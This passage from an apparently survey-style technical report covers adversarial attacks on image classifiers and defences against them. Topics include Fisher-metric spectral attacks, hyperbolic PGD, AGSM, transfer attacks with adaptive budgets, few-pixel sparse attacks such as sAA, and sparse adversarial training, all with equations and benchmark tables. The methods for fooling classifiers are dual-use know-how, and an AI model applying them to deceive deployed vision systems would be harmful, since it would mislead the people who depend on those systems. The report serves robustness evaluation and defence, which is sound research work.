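For a 224 by 224 photograph, $G$ would have about 23 billion entries. To avoid computing $G$, the attack starts from a random $\delta$ and repeatedly replaces it with $G\delta$, scaled to unit length. It computes the product as a weighted sum of gradients, $G\delta = \sum_c p_c\,(g_c \cdot \delta)\, g_c$. On ImageNet, Zhao and colleagues sampled classes instead of summing over all 1,000, which cut the computation from 48 seconds to 3.

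The spectral attack fooled the network with shorter perturbations than a single step along the ordinary gradient. The average length needed fell from 2.11 to 1.80 on MNIST, from 1.11 to 1.06 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.48 to 0.47 on ImageNet. The fooling rate rose from 95.0% to 95.7% on MNIST and from 95.2% to 97.9% on CIFAR-10, and was 100% for both attacks on ImageNet. These gains are small given that the spectral attack needs a gradient for every class. On CIFAR-10, PGD could take ten steps with the same number of gradients.

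The attack also transfers between networks, though unevenly. On MNIST, perturbations computed on two ordinary networks fooled two adversarially trained ones 22.5% of the time on average, while those computed on the adversarially trained networks fooled the ordinary ones 80.5% of the time. With white-box access, the attack fooled all four networks on every image. The adversarially trained networks had trained only on examples made with a single gradient step, which apparently gave them little white-box protection at this budget. This test may have repeated the attack step, since a single spectral step of similar length fooled only about 90% of MNIST images in another test.

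Among 800 test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, those with a larger leading eigenvalue needed smaller perturbations to be misclassified. This relationship can break down when the network is very confident, because every term of $G$ is then close to zero, even if the scores change so steeply that a small perturbation would cause an error.

### Why the two-step attack turns

$G$ describes the network only near the original image, so the attack in *Canonical foliations of neural networks* (Tron, Couellan and Puechmorel, 2022) takes two steps. It first moves along the leading eigenvector, using part of its budget (60% in one experiment). It then recomputes $G$ at the new point and uses the rest of the budget to move along the new leading eigenvector.

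With two inputs and two classes, the points that give the same output form curves, like contour lines on a map. Moving along a curve doesn't change the output, so the best short step crosses it at a right angle. The best direction stays the same if the curves are straight and parallel, but has to change if they bend.

Suppose a classifier only checks whether two pixels lie on the same side of 0.5. Its score is $uv$, where $u$ and $v$ are the pixel values minus 0.5. The score is positive when the pixels are on the same side, and the boundary is the lines $u = 0$ and $v = 0$. At $u = 0.2$, $v = 0.1$, the score falls fastest along (−0.45, −0.89). With a budget of 0.11, a straight step in that direction ends at (0.151, 0.002), just short of the boundary.

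The two-step attack first moves 0.066 in the same direction, to (0.170, 0.041). There the score falls fastest along (−0.23, −0.97), so the attack turns towards the nearer boundary line. It moves the remaining 0.044 in that direction, to (0.160, −0.002), where the classifier makes a mistake.

Tron and colleagues also express the turn through curvature. After a first step $v$, the squared Fisher length of a second step $w$ is approximately

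$$\|\bar w\|_2^2 + \tfrac{1}{3}\,\bar w^T R_v\, \bar w.$$

Here $\bar w$ is the second step written in coordinates that make the metric look flat at the original image, and the matrix $R_v$ combines the metric's curvature with the first step. The curvature term lengthens some directions and shortens others, so it can change which second step is best. Tron and colleagues recomputed $G$ in their toy experiment instead of using this formula.

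That experiment used a small network trained on the same two-input task. Across 5,000 random points, the two-step attack fooled the network at most about half a percentage point more often than the one-step attack. Near the centre, where the curves bend most, the gain was almost one percentage point. On MNIST, the two-step attack helped most at medium budgets, because a straight step is accurate enough at small budgets and the approximations behind both attacks fail at large ones.

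The toy result is weak evidence for the Fisher metric. With two classes, the leading eigenvector is the ordinary gradient direction, so the two-step attack is two gradient steps. Its gain comes from recomputing the gradient, which PGD does at every step. The MNIST network has ten classes, but the two-step attack was again compared with the one-step spectral attack, not with PGD.

### Riemannian PGD for hyperbolic networks

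Some networks represent data in hyperbolic space, where the room available grows exponentially with distance from the centre. This suits tree-like hierarchies, whose branches multiply at each level. A common model is the Poincaré ball, which has radius $1/\sqrt{c}$, where $c$ sets the strength of the curvature. A short step at a point $z$ has a hyperbolic length of $\lambda_z$ times its ordinary length, with

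$$\lambda_z = \frac{2}{1 - c\,\|z\|_2^2}.$$

The factor is 2 at the centre and grows without limit towards the edge.

Van Spengler, Zahálka and Mettes (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Hyperbolic Networks*, adapt PGD to such spaces:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(\exp_{x^t}\left(\alpha \nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right).$$

The exponential map $\exp_x(v)$ starts at $x$ and follows the space's equivalent of a straight line in the direction $v$. The projection $\Pi$ then moves the result to the nearest allowed point, measured by hyperbolic distance. In flat space, $\exp_x(v)$ is $x + v$, and the attack becomes ordinary PGD using the gradient instead of its sign.

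The hyperbolic version isn't always stronger. In a toy problem with four classes on a disk, it seemed to do better when the gradient pointed towards the centre and worse when it pointed outwards. With the cross-entropy loss, a single ordinary gradient step reduced accuracy more than a single hyperbolic one.

Van Spengler and colleagues then attacked Poincaré ResNets, which treat each pixel's colour as a point in a three-dimensional ball. The hyperbolic and ordinary attacks gave nearly the same results on CIFAR-10, and they suggest that the perturbations were too small for curvature to matter. Larger colour changes might not make the results differ much either, because the networks used $c = 0.1$. If colours run from 0 to 1, the factor $\lambda_z$ is then only a third larger for a white pixel than for a black one.

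The networks had different weaknesses. The attacks easily made a Poincaré ResNet mistake a dog for a cat, whereas an ordinary ResNet more readily mistook a truck for a ship. These differences remained under the hyperbolic attack, so van Spengler and colleagues conclude that they come from the patterns the networks learn.

### The Angular Gradient Sign Method

*Angular Gradient Sign Method* (Jo, Yang and Kim, 2026) uses the geometry of the network's features instead of the input's. In hyperbolic features, distance from the centre is supposed to represent a concept's depth in a hierarchy, from general to specific, and the angle to distinguish concepts at the same depth. The paper's attack, AGSM, tries to change only the angle.

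It starts with FGSM, a single sign step that uses the whole budget. Let $h$ be the original features, $\Delta h$ the shift that FGSM causes in them, and $u = h / \|h\|_2$ the outward direction. AGSM removes the outward part of the shift,

$$v = \Delta h - (\Delta h \cdot u)\, u,$$

then goes back to the original image and takes a new sign step that pushes the features along $v$:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sgn}\left(J^T v\right),$$

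where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the image. For example, if $h = (3, 4)$ and $\Delta h = (1, 0)$, the outward part is (0.36, 0.48) and $v$ is (0.64, −0.48). For features on a hyperboloid, another model of hyperbolic space, the attack first maps them to a flat space. A version with repeated steps, PAGD, corresponds to PGD.

The table gives robust accuracy in percent for Poincaré ResNets without a defence, under $\ell_\infty$ budgets.

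| Network and dataset | Budget | Clean | FGSM | AGSM | PGD | PAGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 3.2/255 | 84.8 | 54.4 | 44.5 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 84.8 | 49.6 | 36.7 | 8.9 | 8.4 |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 53.4 | 19.7 | 13.9 | 9.2 | 7.9 |
| ResNet-32, Tiny ImageNet | 8/255 | 30.5 | 8.0 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 5.0 |

In the second row, the fooling rate (one minus robust accuracy) is 50.4% for FGSM and 63.3% for AGSM. With repeated steps, it is 91.1% for PGD and 91.7% for PAGD, so the angular method's advantage shrinks from 12.9 percentage points to 0.6. The large gap between FGSM and PGD conflicts with van Spengler and colleagues' tests, in which ten-step PGD did almost no better than a single step.

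Jo and colleagues tested the two parts of the FGSM shift separately on the CIFAR-100 network. The outward part alone left accuracy at 53.4%, and the angular part alone reduced it to 25.6%. The full FGSM shift reduced it further, to 19.7%, so removing the outward part can't by itself explain AGSM's lead over FGSM. AGSM also uses two backward passes where FGSM uses one, and a comparison with two-step PGD would show how much of the gain comes from the extra gradient.

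The attack also works on HyCoCLIP, a hyperbolic model that matches images with captions. On COCO, the larger of two versions placed a correct caption among its top five for 72.0% of clean images. With an attack budget of 3.2/255, this fell to 20.1% under FGSM, 15.0% under AGSM, 5.4% under PGD and 4.6% under PAGD.

Adversarial training with AGSM has no consistent advantage over training with FGSM. Against AGSM on CIFAR-10, FGSM training gave 52.5% robust accuracy and AGSM training gave 51.1%. On CIFAR-100, FGSM training gave 23.6% and AGSM training gave 25.7%. Jo and colleagues don't state the budget for this test. Their figures for the undefended networks are close to those for PGD and PAGD at 8/255, which suggests that the evaluation used repeated steps.

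### When clipping coincides with apparent robustness

A hyperbolic network can also seem robust for numerical reasons. In *Curvature Under Attack in hZACH-ViT*, Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero (2026) compared four final layers for a small vision transformer that classifies medical images. One layer was linear, and the other three used the distance from an image's features to a learned point for each class, measured in flat, spherical or hyperbolic space.

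At $c = 1$, the hyperbolic version had the lowest attack success rate on all three datasets at all four $\ell_\infty$ budgets. It was also the worst classifier of clean images. Retraining it at $c = 0.1$ improved its clean performance in all 15 paired runs, and removed most of its apparent robustness on the dataset where that robustness had been largest.

The table shows the change from $c = 1$ to $c = 0.1$. Clean F1 is a score between 0 and 1 that gives each class equal weight. The attack success rates are for a budget of 4/255 and cover only images that both versions classified correctly.

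| Dataset | Clean F1 | Attack success (%) | Clean features clipped (%) | Attack states clipped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BloodMNIST | 0.714 → 0.791 | 93.9 → 94.8 | 40.1 → 0 | 40.4 → 0 |
| DermaMNIST | 0.317 → 0.350 | 97.7 → 98.3 | 47.2 → 0 | 44.9 → 0 |
| OrganAMNIST | 0.405 → 0.504 | 89.7 → 99.3 | 44.2 → 0 | 57.9 → 0 |

Computers cannot represent distances reliably at the very edge of the ball, so the software clips any point that gets too close, pulling it back to a fixed radius. At $c = 1$, many features sat at this limit, where pushing them outward or inward hardly moved them. The attack's path through the feature space was also three to five times as long as at $c = 0.1$, and less direct.

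Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero checked whether the attack had lost its gradient. They found no zero or non-finite gradients on clean images across 60 combinations of dataset, training run, geometry and curvature. On OrganAMNIST, the attack also kept getting stronger through all 20 steps. These checks rule out a complete failure of the gradient but not gradient masking, since a non-zero gradient can still point in a poor direction. All the attacks in the study relied on gradients, so a black-box attack would be a useful additional test.

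The same change of curvature in the spherical version raised attack success by at most 1.5 points. In another control on BloodMNIST, they froze a network trained with the linear layer and replaced only that layer. The hyperbolic version was then no longer the hardest to attack, although some runs had as few as three images to test. They don't claim that clipping alone caused the difference in attack success between the two curvatures, because these came from separate training runs and the features changed too.

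### A separate budget for each image

Liu, Zhang and Zhang (2022), in *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes*, use a familiar distance measure but vary the perturbation limit from image to image. Their framework is for attackers who can't see the target network and must compute the perturbation on other networks. A minimum-norm attack such as DeepFool stops just past the decision boundary of the network it is computed on, and the target's boundary may lie further away. Attacks with a large fixed limit transfer better but change many images more than necessary.

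The framework divides the available networks into a training group and a validation group. It runs an ordinary fixed-budget attack on the training group, starting with a small budget. After each run, it checks the probability that the validation group assigns to the correct class. The attack stops if this probability is below a threshold, and otherwise continues from the current image with a larger budget. In the $\ell_\infty$ tests, the budgets were 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 colour levels out of 255. Liu and colleagues call the framework geometry-aware because the right budget depends on how far each image is from the target's decision boundary.

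Adding the framework to one established transfer attack raised its success rate against an undefended network from 63.9% to 69.4%. The harmonic mean of the successful perturbations' budgets fell from 8.7 to 7.4 levels. However, Liu and colleagues chose the threshold by checking which perturbations fooled the target, which a real attacker may be unable to do. A 2021 competition was a stronger test because entrants had no access to the defended models. The framework, with a fixed threshold of 0.01, took first place among 1,559 teams.

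Results on defended networks depend heavily on the type of change. The next table gives accuracy in percent on 1,000 ImageNet images. The feature attack uses the same framework but alters colours and textures without an $\ell_\infty$ limit.

| Network | Clean | White-box PGD, 4/255 | Transferred $\ell_\infty$ attack, up to 20/255 | Transferred feature attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L, no adversarial training | 99.1 | 0.0 | 66.6 | 61.8 |
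| Fast adversarial training | 66.9 | 35.7 | 64.7 | 28.5 |
| ResNeXt-101, adversarially trained | 80.3 | 52.2 | 78.7 | 47.8 |

The transferred $\ell_\infty$ attack barely affects the adversarially trained networks, even though it may use five times the budget of white-box PGD. An adaptive budget doesn't make up for not having the target's gradients. The feature attack does far more damage because it makes changes that these networks weren't trained on.

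### What GAP refers to

Searches found no primary paper on a geometry-aware gradient attack named GAP, so this report can't describe its algorithm or results. The closest name is GA, which Liu and colleagues use for their framework, as in "GA-DTMI-FGSM". GA refers to how they choose the budget, not to a particular gradient step.

GAP is an established abbreviation for Generative Adversarial Perturbations, a method that Poursaeed and colleagues introduced in 2018. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack*, describe how it works. Instead of optimising a perturbation for each image, the attacker trains a second network, the generator, to produce perturbations. The training loss combines a limit on the perturbation with the loss of the classifier under attack, and the target is the class that the classifier considers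 least likely. If $g_\phi$ is the generator and $t$ the target class, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[L(\theta, x + g_\phi(x), t)\right]$$

over the generator's weights $\phi$, while the classifier's weights $\theta$ stay fixed.

Generative Adversarial Perturbations (GAP) uses gradients only to train a generator, which can then attack a new image with a single forward pass, whereas PGD computes new gradients for every image. This makes GAP fast for large numbers of images, but the attacker first needs training data. GAP doesn't estimate the distance to the decision boundary, so its results are not evidence about geometry-aware attacks.

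## Results on undefended networks and networks trained for other norms

An undefended network has almost no resistance to changes in a few pixels. In tests from *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, a standard CIFAR-10 network still classified 20.6% of images correctly when the attacker could change three pixels, 5.7% at five pixels and 0.1% at ten. The attack was Sparse-AutoAttack (sAA), which combines both variants of sPGD with Sparse-RS and counts an image as broken if any of the three breaks it.

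The next table gives robust accuracy (in percent) from Zhong and Liu. The sPGD column shows whichever variant did better on each network. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 used budgets of 8/255 for $\ell_\infty$, 0.5 for $\ell_2$ and 12 for $\ell_1$. On CIFAR-100, the $\ell_1$ budget was 6.

| Trained against | Method and network | Clean | sPGD | Sparse-RS | sAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10, 20 pixels** | | | | | |
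| nothing | ResNet-18 | 93.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | GD, PreActResNet-18 | 87.4 | 9.0 | 6.1 | 5.3 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | PORT, ResNet-18 | 84.6 | 9.1 | 8.5 | 6.7 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | DKL, WideResNet-28 | 92.2 | 9.9 | 7.0 | 6.1 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | DM, WideResNet-28 | 92.4 | 9.9 | 6.7 | 5.9 |
| $\ell_2$ | HAT, PreActResNet-18 | 90.6 | 8.5 | 12.7 | 7.2 |
| $\ell_2$ | PORT, ResNet-18 | 89.8 | 5.8 | 10.5 | 4.9 |
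| $\ell_2$ | DM, WideResNet-28 | 95.2 | 12.0 | 14.9 | 10.2 |
| $\ell_2$ | FDA, WideResNet-28 | 91.8 | 15.8 | 18.8 | 14.1 |
| $\ell_1$ | $\ell_1$-APGD, PreActResNet-18 | 80.7 | 17.9 | 25.0 | 16.9 |
| $\ell_1$ | Fast-EG-$\ell_1$, PreActResNet-18 | 76.2 | 18.1 | 24.6 | 16.8 |
| **CIFAR-100, 10 pixels** | | | | | |
| nothing | ResNet-18 | 74.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | HAT, PreActResNet-18 | 61.5 | 11.6 | 9.3 | 8.5 |
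| $\ell_\infty$ | FDA, PreActResNet-18 | 56.9 | 14.9 | 12.3 | 11.6 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | DKL, WideResNet-28 | 73.8 | 10.5 | 6.3 | 6.1 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | DM, WideResNet-28 | 72.6 | 12.7 | 8.2 | 8.0 |
| $\ell_1$ | $\ell_1$-APGD, PreActResNet-18 | 63.2 | 19.7 | 22.1 | 18.5 |
| $\ell_1$ | Fast-EG-$\ell_1$, PreActResNet-18 | 59.4 | 18.6 | 21.0 | 17.3 |
| **ImageNet-100, 200 pixels** | | | | | |
| nothing | ResNet-34 | 83.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

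The short names stand for training methods. GD, PORT and DM train on extra images from generative models, FDA uses strong data augmentation, HAT adds "helper" examples, and DKL changes the loss. The last two methods, $\ell_1$-APGD and Fast-EG-$\ell_1$, are named after the attacks they train against.

Undefended networks fail on all three datasets and on a fourth. Zhong and Liu's undefended traffic-sign classifier has 99.9% clean accuracy, but sAA reduces its accuracy to 0.3% by changing up to 600 pixels per image. Sparse-RS alone reduces it only to 18.0%, so the choice of attack can matter even without a defence.

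Few-pixel perturbations can also fool networks they weren't computed for. Zhong and Liu computed 20-pixel perturbations on one undefended CIFAR-10 network and tested them on another. Perturbations from a VGG-11 fooled a ResNet-18 43.9% of the time with projected sPGD and 28.4% with Sparse-RS. In the opposite direction, the rates were 48.0% and 37.4%. The absolute rates are hard to interpret because projected sPGD fooled the ResNet-18 only 50.8% of the time even with that network's own gradients. In the main test, the same budget was enough to break every image. Zhong and Liu used larger step sizes for the transfer test but don't explain the gap.

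### What dense adversarial training gains

Every adversarially trained network in the table does better than its undefended counterpart, but all of them keep less than a third of their clean accuracy. The CIFAR-10 results seem solid. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reran sAA on eight networks with the same training methods and architectures, using 1,000 or 2,000 test images instead of all 10,000, and its figures differ from Zhong and Liu's by at most 1.2 points.

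At smaller budgets, the benefit is much larger. With five changed pixels, the GD network keeps 44.3% and the $\ell_2$ version of PORT keeps 59.7%, compared with 5.7% for the undefended network. At 30 pixels, the GD network falls to 0.7% and PORT to zero. Training against faint changes to the whole image therefore protects against large changes to a few pixels, but this protection shrinks quickly as more pixels are changed.

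The networks differ in size and training data as well as in the norm they were trained against. PORT and DM allow a cleaner comparison, because Zhong and Liu tested an $\ell_\infty$ and an $\ell_2$ version of each on the same architecture. The $\ell_2$ version of DM keeps nearly twice as much accuracy as the $\ell_\infty$ version at every budget (43.1% against 22.6% at 10 pixels, for example). The $\ell_2$ version of PORT is ahead at 10 pixels (30.6% against 25.0%) but behind at 20 (4.9% against 6.7%), so testing at only one of these budgets would not have shown which version does better at the other.

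### Little gain on most ImageNet networks

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* also tested an undefended ResNet-50 and four $\ell_\infty$-trained networks on 1,000 images from the full ImageNet. The table shows robust accuracy in percent. The names in brackets are the researchers who led the training work.

| Network | sAA, 20 pixels | sAA, 50 pixels | sAA, 100 pixels | σ-zero, 50 pixels | PGD0, 50 pixels |
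|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, undefended | 17.6 | 2.6 | 0.3 | 5.7 | 48.2 |
| ResNet-18, $\ell_\infty$ (Salman) | 11.4 | 4.2 | 1.3 | 5.5 | 26.7 |
| ResNet-50, $\ell_\infty$ (Salman) | 19.1 | 7.6 | 3.7 | 8.1 | 36.6 |
| ResNet-50, $\ell_\infty$ (Wong) | 16.9 | 7.6 | 4.6 | 6.9 | 29.7 |
| XCiT-S12, $\ell_\infty$ (Debenedetti) | 46.1 | 28.4 | 14.7 | 37.2 | 55.1 |

At 20 pixels, the undefended ResNet-50 is about as robust as the two $\ell_\infty$-trained ResNet-50s. Adversarially trained ImageNet networks usually misclassify more clean images, and those errors count against them here, so the training may protect some of the images they classify correctly. At 50 and 100 pixels, the $\ell_\infty$-trained networks are more robust than the undefended one, but by no more than five points.

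The XCiT, a transformer, does far better than the others. Without an undefended XCiT for comparison, there is no way to tell how much of this advantage comes from the architecture and how much from the training. On CIFAR-10, an $\ell_\infty$-trained XCiT has a much smaller advantage. It keeps 8.9% at 20 pixels, while four convolutional networks keep between 5.2% and 7.6%.

### How much the figures depend on the attack

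An evaluator relying on the PGD0 column would wrongly conclude that the undefended ResNet-50 is much more robust than three of the four adversarially trained networks. Under sAA at the same budget, it is the weakest of the five.

On CIFAR-10, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compared the attacks on nine networks from RobustBench, a public collection of adversarially trained models. Five were trained against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations and four against $\ell_2$. With a budget of 20 pixels, σ-zero and PGD0 left 1.8 to 5.8 times as many images unbroken as sAA. The ratio was highest on the $\ell_2$ version of PORT, where σ-zero left 26.9% and sAA 4.7%, and lowest on FDA, where PGD0 left 24.4% and sAA 13.7%.

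The comparison is somewhat unfair to σ-zero, which ran with its default settings and without a budget, and which minimises the number of changed colour values rather than pixels. At a budget of 20 pixels, changing 21 values in 21 different pixels counts as a failure, while changing all 60 values in 20 pixels counts as a success. This problem does not apply to PGD0, which takes the pixel budget directly and had 100 restarts of 100 steps each.

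σ-zero does much better on ImageNet. On Wong's ResNet-50 it left 6.9% at 50 pixels, slightly less than the 7.6% left by sAA, and on Salman's two networks it was within 1.3 points of sAA. Its poor results on CIFAR-10 are therefore not a reason to leave it out of an ImageNet evaluation.

In Zhong and Liu's CIFAR-10 tests with a 20-pixel budget, the weaker attacks overestimate robustness more on adversarially trained networks than on the undefended one, the reverse of the pattern for PGD0 on ImageNet. SAIF leaves the undefended network with 3.2% accuracy, close to the true figure of zero. It leaves the four $\ell_\infty$-trained networks with between 38.5% and 42.7%, while sAA leaves them with less than 7%.

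The strongest attack in sAA depends on the network. In Zhong and Liu's CIFAR-10 results, Sparse-RS is stronger than sPGD on every $\ell_\infty$-trained network and weaker on every $\ell_2$- and $\ell_1$-trained one. The training norm can't fully explain this, because sPGD is much stronger on the $\ell_\infty$-trained CIFAR-10 XCiT, leaving 9.7% accuracy compared with 16.3% for Sparse-RS. The pixel budget also matters, since on the three $\ell_\infty$-trained ImageNet ResNets, Sparse-RS is stronger at 20 pixels and sPGD at 100. Zhong and Liu saw a similar shift on CIFAR-10 and point out that a random search has fewer combinations to cover when the budget is small.

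The small robust accuracies measured with sAA on the $\ell_\infty$- and $\ell_2$-trained networks are partly due to sAA missing some adversarial examples. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* introduces Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), an attack that swaps pixels in and out of the perturbation. GRS uses the gradient to choose which swaps to try, but keeps a swap only if it lowers the margin. On the five $\ell_\infty$-trained CIFAR-10 networks, robust accuracy at 20 pixels was 5.2–8.9% under sAA alone. Counting an image as broken if either sAA or GRS broke it reduced this to 2.6–7.4%. On the four $\ell_2$-trained networks, the range fell from 4.7–13.7% to 3.9–11.1%.

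### Why robustness need not carry over

Even a linear model can be robust under one norm and fragile under another. For example, suppose two models classify a 100-pixel greyscale image by the sign of a score $w \cdot x$. Model A gives every pixel a weight of 0.1. Model B gives one pixel a weight of 3 and the other 99 a weight of 0. The table shows how far an attacker can move each score.

| | Every pixel shifted by 8/255 | Two pixels changed by 1 |
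|---|---|---|
| Model A: 100 weights of 0.1 | 100 × 0.1 × 0.031 = 0.31 | 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 |
| Model B: one weight of 3 | 3 × 0.031 = 0.09 | 3 |

If both models give an image a score of 0.25, the faint shift fools only A, and changing two pixels fools only B. Training that penalised only errors under the $\ell_\infty$ budget would favour B.

An $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\varepsilon$ can change a linear score by at most $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. An $\ell_2$ budget of $\varepsilon$ can change it by at most $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$. An attacker who can change $n$ input values by 1 each can change the score by up to the sum of the $n$ largest absolute weights. Shrinking one of these quantities limits the others only loosely.

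To see how loosely, suppose the worst perturbation allowed under one of the usual training budgets uses up the whole margin of a linear model on colour images. The next table shows the furthest a few-pixel attack could then move the score, as a multiple of that margin, assuming all three values of each attacked pixel can move by 1 in the harmful direction.

| Just safe against | 1 pixel | 10 pixels | 20 pixels |
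|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 31.9 | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 3.5 | 11.0 | 15.5 |
| $\ell_1$, 12 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 5.0 |

If a classifier is safe under the $\ell_\infty$ budget, its absolute weights sum to at most 255/8, or 31.9, times the margin, but all of that weight may sit in a single pixel. If it is safe under the $\ell_2$ budget, $\|w\|_2$ is at most twice the margin, so changing the $3k$ values in $k$ pixels can move the score by at most $2\sqrt{3k}$ margins. If it is safe under an $\ell_1$ budget of 12, which lets the attacker change 12 values by 1, its 12 largest absolute weights add up to at most one margin and its 60 largest to at most five.

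A multiple above 1 means only that an attack may succeed. Still, the calculation suggests that $\ell_1$ training should carry over best and $\ell_\infty$ training worst.

### Testing the account on ℓ1-trained networks

Zhong and Liu's results mostly follow that order. The next table gives robust accuracy under sAA, in percent, for their four CIFAR-10 networks that share the PreActResNet-18 architecture and were trained against $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ or $\ell_1$ perturbations.

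| Trained against | Method | Clean | 10 pixels | 15 pixels | 20 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | GD | 87.4 | 23.2 | 11.3 | 5.3 |
| $\ell_2$ | HAT | 90.6 | 34.5 | 16.6 | 7.2 |
| $\ell_1$ | $\ell_1$-APGD | 80.7 | 45.9 | 29.0 | 16.9 |
| $\ell_1$ | Fast-EG-$\ell_1$ | 76.2 | 43.2 | 28.0 | 16.8 |

The $\ell_1$-trained networks have the lowest clean accuracy and the highest robust accuracy at every budget. On CIFAR-100, too, both have higher robust accuracy than any of the $\ell_\infty$-trained networks.

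Zhong and Liu suggest that $\ell_1$ training helps because the $\ell_1$ norm is the tightest convex relaxation of $\ell_0$, and because $\ell_1$ attacks produce fairly sparse perturbations. The training budget of 12 limits this effect, since covering every possible change to 20 colour pixels would take a budget of 60. Their comparison doesn't include training with larger $\ell_1$ budgets, which would test the explanation directly.

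The advantage of $\ell_1$ training is also less clear when compared with larger networks. At 10 pixels, the $\ell_2$-trained FDA network keeps 43.8%, slightly more than Fast-EG-$\ell_1$, and the $\ell_2$ version of DM keeps 43.1%. Both are WideResNets, so their size or training data may make up for a less suitable norm. At 20 pixels, both $\ell_1$-trained networks are ahead again. Neither paper tests GRS on an $\ell_1$-trained network, so the lead might shrink under a stronger attack.

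It is harder to explain with the linear account why $\ell_\infty$ training helps at all on CIFAR-10. Training evidently doesn't produce the account's worst case, in which one pixel has all the weight. Adversarial training tends to shrink the whole gradient, as the measurements behind SuperDeepFool showed for $\ell_2$ training, and smaller gradients would weaken the effect of most pixels. The linear account shows that robustness can fail to carry over to other norms, but we can't use it to predict how much will carry over.

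Real networks are also far from linear when a pixel changes completely. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* measured this by stopping a search partway and testing every remaining pixel. On the GD network, adding the pixels that the gradient ranked in the top 0.1% should have lowered the margin by 0.461 on average but lowered it by only 0.072. On Salman's ImageNet ResNet-18, the margin should have fallen by 0.074 but rose by 0.020. Across the nine RobustBench networks, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was only 0.10 to 0.28.

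The effects of different pixels are roughly additive, though. When the search swapped one pixel for another, the change in the margin almost equalled the sum of the two separate changes, with correlations of 0.95 to 1.00 across the networks. This result covers only single swaps, but it suggests that the score is better modelled as a rough sum of curved effects, one for each pixel, than as a weighted sum.

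In such a model, $\ell_\infty$ training controls each curve only within 8/255 of the original colour, and an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 lets a single channel change by at most half of the colour range. An $\ell_1$ budget of 12 allows complete changes to a few pixels, so such changes can occur during training. This would explain the lead of the $\ell_1$-trained networks without assuming that the score is linear, but the measurements of pixel effects did not include any $\ell_1$-trained network.

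## Training a network against sparse attacks

The most direct way to protect a network from few-pixel changes is to train it on them. This requires an attack that finds strong perturbations quickly, because adversarial training needs a new perturbation for every image in every batch. Croce and Hein used PGD0 for adversarial training in 2019. Zhong and Liu instead use sPGD in two training methods called sAT and sTRADES.

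### The two losses

sAT (sparse adversarial training) is the min-max training of Mądry and colleagues with sPGD as the inner attack. Its loss is $L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$, the cross-entropy on the perturbed image.

sTRADES takes its loss from TRADES, a method that Hongyang Zhang and colleagues published in 2019:

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \sum_c p_c(x) \log \frac{p_c(x)}{p_c(x+\delta)}.$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the predictions on the clean and perturbed images, weighted by $\beta$, which is usually 6. The correct label appears only in the first term, so the second penalizes differences between the two predictions even when the clean prediction is wrong.

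Suppose a network with two classes gives a clean image of a cat a probability of 0.7 for "cat", and the perturbation lowers this to 0.2. The sAT loss is $-\log 0.2 = 1.61$. The sTRADES loss is 0.36 for the clean image plus 6 × 0.58 for the divergence, or 3.85 in total. If the probability stayed at 0.7 after the perturbation, the divergence would be zero, but the sAT loss would still be 0.36, and training would keep pushing the prediction towards certainty. In sTRADES, the clean prediction acts as a soft label for the perturbed image, meaning one that spreads its weight over several classes.

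In both methods, sPGD looks for perturbations that raise the cross-entropy. The TRADES loss affects only the weights.

### Fitting sPGD into the training loop

Zhong and Liu limited sPGD to 20 iterations per batch and made three other changes to the attack. They tested each of the three on a CIFAR-10 network trained with sTRADES. The table shows robust accuracy under sAA at 20 pixels, in percent.

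| Training choice | Robust accuracy for each option |
|---|---|
| Gradient variant | projected only 41.5; unprojected only 39.4; switching every five epochs 51.5; random for each batch **61.7** |
| Training budget, in pixels | 20: 34.0; 40: 39.7; 80: 54.5; 120: **61.7**; 160: 60.2; 200: 55.5 |
| Iterations without a mask change before a redraw | 3: 51.7; 10: **61.7**; 20: 60.0 |

Choosing randomly between the projected and unprojected gradient requires no extra computation, since each batch still needs only one attack. It also beats switching between them every five epochs by ten points. Perhaps five epochs are long enough for the network to adapt to one variant and lose some of its resistance to the other.

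The second change, called the "multi-$\epsilon$ strategy", is to train with a single budget larger than the one used in the test. The best training budget is six times the test budget. If an attack picked pixels at random, it would change a given pixel of a CIFAR-10 image 2% of the time with a budget of 20 and 12% of the time with a budget of 120. A larger budget therefore exposes the network to changes in many more places, even when the attack picks its pixels badly.

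The third change gives the attack more time to refine each set of pixels. With the default wait of three iterations, a run of 20 iterations can redraw the mask six times, but a wait of ten leaves only one redraw that the attack can still use.

### Clean and robust accuracy

The next table compares sAT and sTRADES with networks trained on PGD0. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy under sAA, in percent. Zhong and Liu trained a separate network for each CIFAR-10 budget, so the first three rows do not show how one network performs under increasingly strong attacks.

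| Test | PGD0 | PGD0 with TRADES | sAT | sTRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 pixels | 85.8 / 15.1 | 90.6 / 13.9 | 86.4 / 57.4 | 89.8 / 71.6 |
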